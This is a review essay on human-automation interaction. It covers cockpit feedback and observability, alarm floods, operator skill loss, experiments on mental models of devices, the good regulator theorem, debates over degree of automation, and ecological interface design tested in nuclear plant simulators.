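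Klein and colleagues reject the advice to build automation that people barely notice, because they think operators need a model of the machine as a participant in the work. They concede that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreement that human teams rely on. They argue for a design goal and report no experiment. Coactive design, a later method for designing human-robot teams, also emphasizes how teammates depend on each other.

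### What useful feedback shows

A reading of "20 degrees" on the control wheel means little to a pilot who does not know that the autopilot's limit is 22.9 degrees, and it does not show how the angle has changed over time. If the 747 had instead displayed the wheel's movement over the past two minutes, with the limit marked, the captain could have seen at 10:13:10 that the autopilot was using 87 percent of its available control, up from 31 percent half a minute earlier. That warning would have come 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

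Useful feedback also shows what the automation will do next. In the MD-88 simulator incident, the autopilot had lost its instruction to level off at 5,000 feet. A picture of the planned climb continuing through that altitude would have shown the missing instruction before the aircraft got there. Woods and Sarter complain that cockpit displays generally showed only the current configuration, often as small mode labels. One pilot told them that changes could go unnoticed "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter cite the moving map as a success because a pilot can see the aircraft's position and the route ahead at a glance. Vertical navigation needs a similar display, but it is harder to draw because it involves three dimensions and time.

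Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn such ideas into fourteen rules for designers. Under these rules, a display should show present values alongside past and expected future values. It should also show the automation's current mode, that mode's goals and the conditions that will end it. It should let users judge when the automation's model of the world is wrong, even if the automation cannot detect the error.

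An autopilot can measure how far it has turned a wheel, so it could report, as a first officer would, that it was nearing the limit of its control. Such reports are not enough when automation can't detect its own error. A self-driving car with mud on its sensors, for example, may register obstacles on a clear road without detecting that anything is wrong. Its display then has to show the car's interpretation next to other evidence about the road, so that a person can see that they disagree.

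The fourteen rules draw on a review of 120 articles. Two groups of practitioners, first eight people and then thirteen, tried them out and commented on them. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation. Designers' comments can improve the wording but do not show whether operators do better with displays that follow the rules.

### Information that nobody noticed

Norman conceded that none of the three crews lacked information in the technical sense. Both autopilots visibly moved the control wheel that the pilots use. By Kalman's rank test, a display that includes the wheel is enough to reveal a fuel imbalance, but the crew with the leak did not see it until a fuel gauge had made them suspicious.

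While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. Normal cockpit work drew attention elsewhere, and the participants decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue. One informal run is weak evidence, but it suggests that neither information nor knowledge is enough by itself, since the second officer had the cue in front of them and had read about what it could mean.

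The China Airlines captain missed the roll shown on the attitude indicator, the main instrument for seeing whether the wings are level, which sits right beside the airspeed indicator. The aircraft rolled from level to 64 degrees over 52 seconds while the captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. The captain might also have missed a new gauge for the autopilot's remaining control, which would have been much less prominent.

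For this reason Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from data availability, the mere presence of data somewhere in the cockpit. Klein and colleagues saw this difference at an Army exercise. When a critical event appeared on a large shared display, the brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure the officer had seen it, because the display gave the commander no way to tell.

### Why adding alarms can make matters worse

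An alarm can attract attention when a reading crosses a set value, but Norman criticises fixed thresholds, as do Klein and colleagues, who expect them typically to trip too early or too late. For the 747's control wheel, an alarm set at 5 degrees might have sounded during routine corrections, and crews would have learned to ignore it. One set at 22 degrees would have sounded when the autopilot had almost no room left to correct. A value in between would be better, but the same wheel angle can be harmless in a passing gust and serious if it has been growing for a minute.

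Alarms also accumulate as designers add them after incidents. Each one may look sensible when it is added, but a serious fault sets off many at once. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. At the Milford Haven refinery, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident. As trouble grows, people need more information but have less attention to spare, so badly designed signals do the most harm in the situations they are meant for.

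This objection is strong against adding feedback one piece at a time, but weaker against Woods and Sarter's recommendation to organise feedback around events and design each signal together with all the others that might be present. On the 747, the dead engine took its generator off line, reduced the airspeed and pulled the aircraft to the right. Four separate alarms would have left the crew to work out how these problems were connected. A display built around the event could have shown that engine 4 was giving no thrust, that the autopilot was holding the aircraft straight with the wheel, and how much control remained. It could have started unobtrusively and become more prominent as the remaining control shrank. Jalaeian and colleagues likewise advise designers to interrupt people as little as possible, because a forceful but misleading signal can seriously degrade performance.

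Building such displays is difficult. Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive wheel movement or for fuel disappearing from the wrong tank, but that the next incident would involve some other system. A general solution needs a program that can infer from the control settings what should be happening, for example that tank 3 should not be emptying while tank 2 feeds the engines. In 1989 nobody knew how to build such a program, or how to make it alert operators without constant unwanted interruptions. Designers can organise a display only around events they have thought of, so detecting any other event depends on operators noticing a pattern that looks wrong.

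The reply could also make the feedback view impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a display that failed was badly organised. But Woods and Sarter offer a test that a display could fail, which is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. Experimenters can apply this test by introducing a fault that participants have no reason to expect, then comparing how many people find it with each display and how long they take.

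## The view that operators need to know how the system works

A display helps operators only if they understand what it shows. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators gain this understanding by controlling the process, and that automation takes that practice away. On the rare occasions when they have to take over, they then need more knowledge than their ordinary work requires.

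### How automation removes the practice it depends on

Operators who learn to run a plant without formal teaching form beliefs about what the process can do and use them to think of things to try. Operators need the same beliefs to devise a new strategy for an unusual fault. Bainbridge saw two obstacles for those who only watch. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Operators who have been taught it only in a classroom will probably not understand much of it, and they will not remember much because nothing in their work has tied it to a task.

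Manual skill also fades. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice's output swings around the target. An operator who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like a novice again. If the output swings after that operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's clumsy corrections.

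Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had made predictions and decisions about what to do next. An operator who comes to the controls because of an alarm has had no time to do this.

Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but they have lost skill through automation and are busier because of the fault. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, an automated plant could run well for decades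 before the loss of skill became apparent.

Most of this is inferred from general findings about memory and attention. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, cites more direct evidence from Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. Bainbridge also cited Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single quantity better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much else to do. The added workload of staying in practice can therefore outweigh the benefit.

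### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is not possible, they need simulators, and the kind of simulator depends on what they have to learn. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. They can learn to recognise some faults from pictures of the control panel, provided that the fault shows in a steady set of readings and the operator has time to wait for them to settle. If the fault shows in how readings change, the simulator has to reproduce the changes.

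No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For such faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies and having them practise solving problems from whatever information is available. She thought relying on written procedures was inadequate because they can't cover every possibility and the operator is there to fill the gaps. The stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island, however, was a known fault. Engineers had analysed it after Davis-Besse, so instructors could have put it into a simulator exercise.

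Training does not solve everything. Bainbridge would have a process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, because no person can react in time. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may need the largest investment in training people.

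Bainbridge also worried that easy-to-understand displays might leave operators knowing less about the underlying process, because people remember material better when they have had to think about its meaning.

### A control panel with and without an explanation

Bainbridge argued that operators need knowledge of the process, but that is a broad category. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used a small control panel to narrow down which knowledge operators need. The panel had a power switch, a three-position selector, two firing buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash.

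A computer simulated the device behind the panel, a weapon from the television series *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship to an energy booster and then to two stores of energy, the main and secondary accumulators. The selector connects one accumulator to the "phaser bank", and that accumulator's button fires the bank. The secondary accumulator has no light, but the booster and the main accumulator each have one that comes on only if the part is working and receiving power.

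In the first experiment, 20 people (the model group) read this explanation, studied a diagram and had to pass a test. Another 20 (the rote group) did none of this. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Everyone took a test straight afterwards and a second one with instructions to shorten the procedures where possible. A week later, 37 of the 40 came back for a third test.

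| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Average errors per procedure during teaching | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct on the first test | 82% | 70% |
| Correct when asked to find shortcuts | 81% | 60% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Use of shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught, after a week | 16.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

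The explanation took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn and saved about 760 seconds of training, so the model group spent about six minutes longer in total. At that rate, it would have taken about 15 procedures for the training time saved to equal the time spent learning the explanation.

The advantage in learning time was concentrated in a few procedures. In two of them, an accumulator has failed and the operator has to switch to the other one. The rote group took 390 and 380 seconds to learn these two procedures, and the model group took 183 and 137. An operator who has the diagram in mind can see that switching accumulators is the obvious thing to do, and doesn't have to learn the procedure as an arbitrary sequence.

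The explanation also did some harm. Members of the model group sometimes wrongly decided that the device could not work and gave up without pressing a firing button. This mistake made up 28 percent of their errors, compared with 5 percent of the rote group's. Both groups did badly when the phaser bank had failed. The main accumulator's light showed that power had got that far, so trying the secondary accumulator was pointless, but most people tried it anyway. A week later, only 11 percent of the model group and 21 percent of the rote group handled this fault correctly, so people can know everything they need to make an inference and still not make it.

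### Inferring the procedures

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the explanation helped because people could work out a procedure they had not learned or had partly forgotten. Their second experiment tested this by teaching no procedures. Ten people, five with the explanation and five without, had to make the device work while thinking aloud.

The model group needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five people in the rote group first found a procedure that takes only five actions, but they needed an average of 26 to find it. On their first run through the eight malfunctions, the model group averaged 9.2 actions per malfunction and the rote group 23.1. Most of the rote group's early button presses made no sense given how the device worked, such as pressing one accumulator's button with the selector set to the other. One participant in the model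 group tried to fire with the power off, but only to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

Some of the rote group also thought that the machine behaved at random or that the experimenters were changing the rules, and one felt like throwing the machine out of the window. By its third run, though, the rote group averaged 8.2 actions, about the same as the model group's 8.4 on its second.

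Kieras and Bovair concluded from these results that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets the user infer what to do. Such knowledge can help even if it is shallow and incomplete. It has little value when the procedures are easy or well practised, which is why people can make telephone calls without knowing anything about exchanges. It should matter most for new goals, malfunctions and half-forgotten procedures, which are much the same conditions as in the rare takeovers that Bainbridge described.

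### Connections, principles and purposes

The explanation had mixed several kinds of information, including a motivating story, the purpose of the parts and the way they connected. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with 30 people. Some learned which control sat on which path between which parts, either with the *Star Trek* story or with neutral names such as "buffer" and "pulser". Others read only the story, in a text of about the same length that explained why starships needed the weapon and the imaginary physics behind it, and they also had to pass a test. The rest learned nothing about the inside of the device. The table gives the average number of actions people tried in each situation before they finished.

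| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Information about connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by more than two-thirds. The story made no statistically reliable difference, but the two groups that didn't know the connections had only five people each, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Kieras also wrote a program that stored the diagram as a list of statements and used simple rules to trace the flow of power through it. The program could derive the procedures, and it predicted fairly well how long people would pause before each action.

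This result supports only limited conclusions about general principles. The principles in the story concerned "energon rings" and crystals, and no reader could have used them to decide which button to press. The people who knew the connections also relied on a general principle that everyone already knows, that a part needs power to work, and Kieras counted it as part of the useful knowledge.

At Three Mile Island, the wiring of the relief-valve light was a matter of connections, while the boiling of water under falling pressure was a general principle. By Kieras and Bovair's criterion both were worth teaching, because both bear on what to do. Causal knowledge, on this account, earns its place by supplying functional knowledge that nobody has taught. (Whether people can manage with a bare rule about where a system goes wrong is a question that studies of AI advice have taken up.)

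### When a model does not help

Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, adapted the same device for a computer screen and got a very different result. Participants saw the panel alone, the panel with a diagram of how it worked, the panel with step-by-step directions laid over it, or one of two interactive versions of the diagram. Those who saw only the panel were the fastest and made the fewest errors, although Staderman had expected the directions to work best.

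The two results can be at least partly reconciled, because Kieras and Bovair varied what people learned before they began, while Staderman varied what was on the screen as they worked. A diagram on the screen is one more thing to look at, and on a panel with only a few controls it may take more time to read than it saves. Staderman's result is a reason not to assume that a correct model will help merely because it is available, but it is weaker evidence against teaching one thoroughly.

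Knowledge can also be tied to the use for which people learned it. Bainbridge cited work by Duncan on fault-finding in process plants indicating that training people to recognise faults did not prepare them to deal with unknown faults or to choose a remedy. A trainee who can name the fault behind a familiar pattern of readings may have learned only the patterns. This fits Bainbridge's view that people remember knowledge as part of a task. So an operator who passes a test on how the plant works may still be unable to use that knowledge during a fault.

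### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some writers cite a theorem to argue that operators need mental models. It comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If the title were true in its everyday sense, nobody could control a plant well without a model of it, and the dispute over operators' knowledge would be settled.

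In the theorem, a system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to the state with an action, possibly choosing at random among several. The state and the action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation good if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes spread out. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

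The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a best regulator sometimes gets outcome A and sometimes outcome B from the same state, and that A is at least as common overall as B.
2. Change the regulator so that in this state it takes the action leading to B a little less often and the action leading to A a little more often.
3. The more common outcome is now more common still and the other is rarer, which lowers the entropy. The original regulator was therefore not the best, which contradicts the assumption.
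4. So in any one state, all the actions that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing any outcome, which leaves exactly one action for each state.

Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a "model", but it is far weaker than a mental model. A pilot who always disconnects the 737's autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff regulates the thrust perfectly in this sense, without having to know that the autothrottle has different states. The rote group in Kieras and Bovair's second experiment also learned a good mapping, although some of its members thought the device was random.

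Another limit of the theorem is that entropy measures consistency, not success, so an operator who destroyed the reactor core every time would score perfectly. The theorem also allows the regulator's action to depend directly on the true state of the system, so it does not address the problem of observability.

John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator first receives data about the system and has to store a summary of it. It learns only later which of many possible goals to pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the best regulator must keep everything the data reveal about the state of the system, because any detail might matter. Such a summary is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. The result also agrees with the experiments, since knowledge beyond a list of responses becomes valuable when people don't know in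 advance what they will have to do. However, it describes an ideal regulator, and a plant operator can do well enough with much less.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The observer attributes these beliefs, which may be trivial. This result complicates research on operators, because researchers cannot tell from good performance alone what an operator knows.

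### Can anyone measure a mental model?

William Rouse and Nancy Morris had raised a similar doubt about psychology in *On Looking Into the Black Box* (1986). They defined mental models as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do. They worried that the term could become just another name for knowledge. Researchers also cannot observe a mental model directly. If they infer it from behaviour, the result depends partly on which kinds of model they thought to test. If they ask people about it, people may leave out what they can't put into words, or make up an explanation because they were asked for one.

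In Kieras and Bovair's study, a couple of people in the model group seemed to believe that the selector sat between the booster and the accumulators, when it actually sat after them. Many others blamed faults on the connections between parts, although in the simulation the parts themselves failed. These people still found the right procedures, so their errors showed only in their remarks, which might not have matched what guided their actions.

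Researchers can test individual beliefs without recovering an operator's whole mental model by asking for predictions, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots, in situations where different beliefs lead to different answers. For instance, someone who thinks the selector feeds power to the main accumulator should expect that accumulator's light to go out when the selector moves away from it. This method finds only the errors the researcher has thought to look for, much as model checking does with plausible user models.

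### Does automation cost operators their grasp of the system?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more automation does for people, the worse they should cope when it breaks down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis published in 2014 by three of them and covering 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. It rises as a machine takes on more of a task, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it needs less human approval at each step.

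The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the degree of automation with each result. The average correlation with performance was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. The average for situation awareness was −0.29, though awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the automation went from analysing a situation to choosing the action. The correlation there was −0.90, but it comes from only two experiments.

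Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that the participants were mostly students doing laboratory tasks after a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Just one of those, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after a breakdown. It found that the degree of automation had no effect on their performance.

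In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews. They used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, but their workload and handling of failures did not change.

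Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer support went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important and not what the readings were. Someone could answer well from general knowledge of the plant.
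- The operators' own ratings did show a tendency to fall out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- There may have been too few crews to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions and argued that designers of complex systems still had no good evidence for the effect. In slides for a 2021 NASA talk, Wickens still claimed that more automation makes failures worse, and added that transparency can reduce the harm.

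The first objection is the most serious. Because the crews' computer support never failed, the experiment can't show how well they would have managed without it. But the valve failure was a realistic choice. At Three Mile Island, too, a valve stuck while the emergency pumping worked as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson later made a related point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation incidents to argue that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. The objection about the number of crews is weaker. It could explain why the experiment found no difference in how crews handled failures, but not why their situation awareness rose. To explain that rise, Wickens and colleagues have to rely on their criticism of the awareness test, which is reasonable, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

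The laboratory evidence makes it fairly likely that automation can put people out of the loop within a single session, at least if they are new to the task. The question is still open for experienced crews. Neither set of experiments tests Bainbridge's claim that operators slowly lose knowledge over a career. The students had only just learned their tasks, so they had little to forget. Licensed nuclear crews train in simulators throughout their careers, which is one of the remedies Bainbridge proposed, so if automation did them no harm, the training may be the reason.

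## The view that the display should carry the model

Since operators forget what they rarely use, some designers have tried to put that knowledge on the screen. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed the best-known method, ecological interface design. It is named after ecological psychology, which studies people together with the surroundings they act in. Drivers can see most of what they need to steer, but nobody can see water and heat moving through a power station. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen give this as the reason such systems depend so heavily on their displays.

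### Faults that nobody foresaw

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by whether operators or designers are prepared for them. Operators handle familiar events through practice. Procedures and automatic protections cover rare events that designers expected, but operators have to improvise when a rare event is one that nobody expected. Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents in the 1960s, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

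After Three Mile Island, designers commonly drew up a list of possible events and worked out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this method cannot, by definition, cover an event not on the list.

Proponents of this view base the display on normal operation rather than on anticipated faults. A working plant obeys constraints, which are fixed relations between its quantities. Some are laws of nature, such as the conservation of mass, and others follow from how engineers built the plant. A fault changes the plant, so it breaks at least one of these relations. If the display shows every constraint that matters to the plant's goals, an operator can see that something is wrong even if nobody anticipated the fault.

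### A leaking tank

A hypothetical tank holds 20 litres per centimetre of depth. Water flows in at 100 litres a minute and out at 80, so the level should rise by 10 centimetres in 10 minutes, but it rises by only 4. An operator watching the level gauge sees the tank filling, as expected. To notice the problem, the operator would have to subtract the outflow from the inflow, convert the difference into an expected rise, and compare that with the actual rise since a reading 10 minutes earlier.

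An ecological display does this arithmetic and draws the results as two bars, side by side:

- The net flow into the tank is 100 − 80 = 20 litres a minute.
- The measured gain is 4 × 20 ÷ 10 = 8 litres a minute.

When the tank isn't leaking, the bars are the same length. Here they differ by 12 litres a minute, which is the rate of the leak. The operator only has to remember that the bars should match.

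The display needs all three readings. Without the outflow meter, a rise of 4 centimetres would also fit an intact tank delivering 92 litres a minute.

The comparison still works if an automatic controller masks the leak by adjusting the inflow to keep the level constant. With the same leak, the inflow settles at 92 litres a minute, while 80 leave through the outlet. The level gauge stays steady, as the wings stayed level in the fuel-imbalance example, but the bars show a net inflow of 12 litres a minute and a gain of zero.

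### Five descriptions of the same plant

To find the constraints, designers use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. It describes one system at several levels, usually five for an industrial process.

| Level | What it describes | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver 80 litres of water a minute |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy or information | Inflow minus outflow equals the gain in stored water |
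| Generalised function | The basic jobs the plant does | Supplying, storing and delivering water |
| Physical function | The components, their characteristics and connections | The pump, valves and tank, with their settings and capacities |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | The outlet valve is behind the tank, where the floor is wet |

Each level is a means to the one above it, so an operator can move up to see why a part matters and down to see how the plant does a job. An operator who sees that the tank's water balance does not add up can move down and check only the parts that carry or hold that water. Conventional control rooms mostly show component settings and individual readings, so operators have to work out the balances themselves.

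Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which electronics repairers and nuclear operators thought aloud, and their remarks fitted a hierarchy of this kind. Most started at a high level and worked down. This is modest support, because almost any remark can be fitted into a scheme with five flexible levels. Vicente and Rasmussen decline to claim that experts store their knowledge in exactly this form.

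### Skill, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. For how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen rely on Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of control:

- Skill-based control is smooth, practised movement, such as easing a valve open while watching the level rise.
- Rule-based control links a familiar sign to an action, such as closing the inlet when the level reaches a line.
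- Knowledge-based control is reasoning from an understanding of the process, such as working out why the tank is filling too slowly.

Reasoning is slow and prone to error, but people need it to deal with anything new. A display should therefore never make operators reason harder than the task requires, and it should support their reasoning when they need it. Vicente and Rasmussen recommend letting operators act directly on the objects on the screen, giving each constraint its own consistent visual cue, and showing the whole hierarchy as an "externalized mental model".

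The consistent cue is the most ambitious part of the plan. The crew at Three Mile Island followed the rule that a high pressurizer level meant enough water, but this rule failed once water boiled elsewhere in the loop. A rule tied to the mass balance has no such exception, because boiling does not create or destroy water. An operator who follows the rule of acting whenever the two bars differ can handle as many situations as one who reasons from physics.

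There is some evidence that people do better when they can see an answer than when they have to calculate it. In an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who calculated were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely, because some of their mistakes were enormous.

People also tend to trust a display as a complete picture. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the ways a system could fail and asked them to estimate probabilities. People largely ignored any category the researchers had left out, even when told to consider it, and technical experts did the same. A study of management decisions found that people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

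Vicente and Rasmussen take this as a reason to show the constraints in full, but it is also a danger for their own method. If the designers overlook a constraint, operators may overlook it too, and they have little reason to look beyond a display that has always been right. Bainbridge's worry that easy displays leave people knowing less also applies here.

### The DURESS experiments

Vicente and Rasmussen first tested the idea on DURESS, a computer simulation of a heating process with two reservoirs. One of their two displays showed only the component settings and the quantities the operator had to control. The other added the higher levels of the hierarchy, such as the balances.

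Participants with and without theoretical expertise watched the process for 25 to 30 seconds per trial. The process ran normally in some trials, had a single fault in others, and behaved randomly, violating physical law, in the rest. After each trial, participants recalled the final readings and gave a diagnosis. They had no training in fault-finding and received no feedback, so they could not rely on learned rules.

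Diagnosis was better with the fuller display, but mainly among the experts. People who remembered the functional quantities accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, whereas memory for the component settings made no significant difference.

This supports showing the constraints, but it casts doubt on the claim that a display can carry the model. The experts already knew how such a process works, and Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that the display helped because it matched their mental model. The other participants apparently could not understand a broken balance just by seeing it. The fuller display also contained more information, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from arranging that information well. Nor does it test the display during control, since participants did not have to control anything.

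*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study in which participants operated DURESS II, an interactive process simulation, using either an ecological display or a conventional piping diagram. They started the process up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) reports three experiments on a simulated nuclear cooling system, in which adding functional information improved both fault diagnosis and ordinary operation.

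### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a more realistic test of ecological displays. Many laboratory studies had by then found benefits from such displays, but earlier studies of power plants had used university students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who both worked on the test, later argued that laboratory findings about automation may not hold in complex workplaces.

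Six licensed crews came from a boiling-water reactor and worked in a full-scope simulator of the same plant. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers scored only the turbine operators. Each operator used three kinds of display:

- The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels.
- The advanced displays kept the same plant diagrams and added some graphics and small trend charts.
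- The ecological displays showed balances of mass and energy.

Plant procedures could resolve the fault in three of the six scenarios but not in the other three. The first alarm came 5 to 10 minutes into each scenario, and an alert operator might spot the fault before then. The scenario continued for about half an hour after the alarm. Experts had decided beforehand what a good operator would do at each stage, and one of them scored performance during the run. The analysis adjusted the scores for workload.

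| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures could resolve the fault | Little difference | Little difference |
| Procedures could not resolve the fault | Ecological displays better | Little difference |

The displays made no significant difference overall. The benefit depended on both the scenario and the phase, a statistically significant pattern (p = 0.02) that accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. Operators using the ecological displays were better at noticing unforeseen problems but not clearly better at dealing with them, although the theory predicts they would be.

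Noticing early matters because a crew that acts before the alarm may prevent the accident. But the favourable result rests on only six runs per display, since each crew worked through one scenario with each combination of display and scenario type. The expert awarding the points could presumably also see which display was in use. However, the result may understate the benefit, because the operators had only about seven hours of training and most had probably spent years with displays like the traditional ones.

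Catherine Burns and other members of the team analysed situation awareness in the same experiment. It was better with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones when no procedure applied, but not when procedures were available. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, also worked with these crews' results and concluded more cautiously that operators new to the ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators with traditional ones, and might do better with more practice. The evidence for better awareness is therefore weaker than the evidence for earlier detection.

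### Newer control-room tests

In a test published in 2022 by researchers in China, six operators had significantly higher situation awareness in unexpected events with an ecological display than with a traditional or an improved conventional one.

This fits the 2008 finding that ecological displays help when something unforeseen happens. But six operators is again a small sample, and the people who run such tests have usually designed the display themselves.

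A display with a similar purpose, though not an ecological one, produced a less favourable result. In August 2017 Idaho National Laboratory had a three-person crew run a turbine with the plant's old analogue panel, with a proposed digital system, and with the digital system plus an overview screen of key readings. The crew started the turbine several minutes faster with either digital version. The overview led the operators to look more widely across the boards, but workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly among the three setups. The operators preferred the old panel, perhaps because they were familiar with it. Because the study used only one crew, it could have missed all but the largest differences.

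### What happens when a sensor is wrong

The two bars for the tank would also differ by 12 litres a minute if the inflow meter read 12 too high and there were no leak. The display shows that the readings are inconsistent, but the operator still has to find out why. A second inflow meter would help. If both inflow meters read 100, the likely causes are a leak, a bad outflow meter or a bad level sensor.

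Small meter errors limit what the display can reveal. If each flow meter is accurate to within 2 percent, the net flow could be wrong by as much as 3.6 litres a minute. That error could hide a leak of 3 litres a minute, though not one of 12, and waiting longer won't help if the meters are always wrong by the same amount. An operator who often sees slightly unequal bars may also learn to ignore them.

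Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that measurements can be noisy and that some important quantities have no sensors. They reply that a computer can sometimes estimate a missing quantity from others. Such estimates can be risky. If the computer estimated the inflow from the command sent to the inlet valve, a jammed valve would make the estimate wrong, and the display would have the same flaw as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. An estimate can help detect a fault only if the fault does not affect both the estimate and the value it is compared with.

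### Cost and slow adoption

Designers can only show constraints they know about, so someone has to analyse the plant thoroughly before drawing anything. Turning the analysis into pictures is also difficult. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007) found the method's visual principles abstract and sometimes hard to apply, and proposed a more structured procedure in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*.

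An alternative is to ask operators what they need. Yao, Lu and colleagues, in *Looking for situation awareness in nuclear power plant*, interviewed experienced operators of a reactor's water supply system and organised their answers by goal. Interviews are good at capturing what people use in their work, including things a designer would not think of. They are less likely to uncover what operators would need in an event none of them has experienced, which is the kind of event ecological design is meant for.

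More than fifteen years after ecological design appeared, Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had yet to adopt it widely, partly because there were few realistic studies. Adoption is also difficult in practice because the method is most useful when designers can rethink a whole control room, and operating plants seldom offer that opportunity. Idaho National Laboratory recommends that US plants modernise one system at a time, during refuelling or maintenance shutdowns that typically last thirty days. Each change costs money, may need regulatory approval and has to work alongside the old panels.

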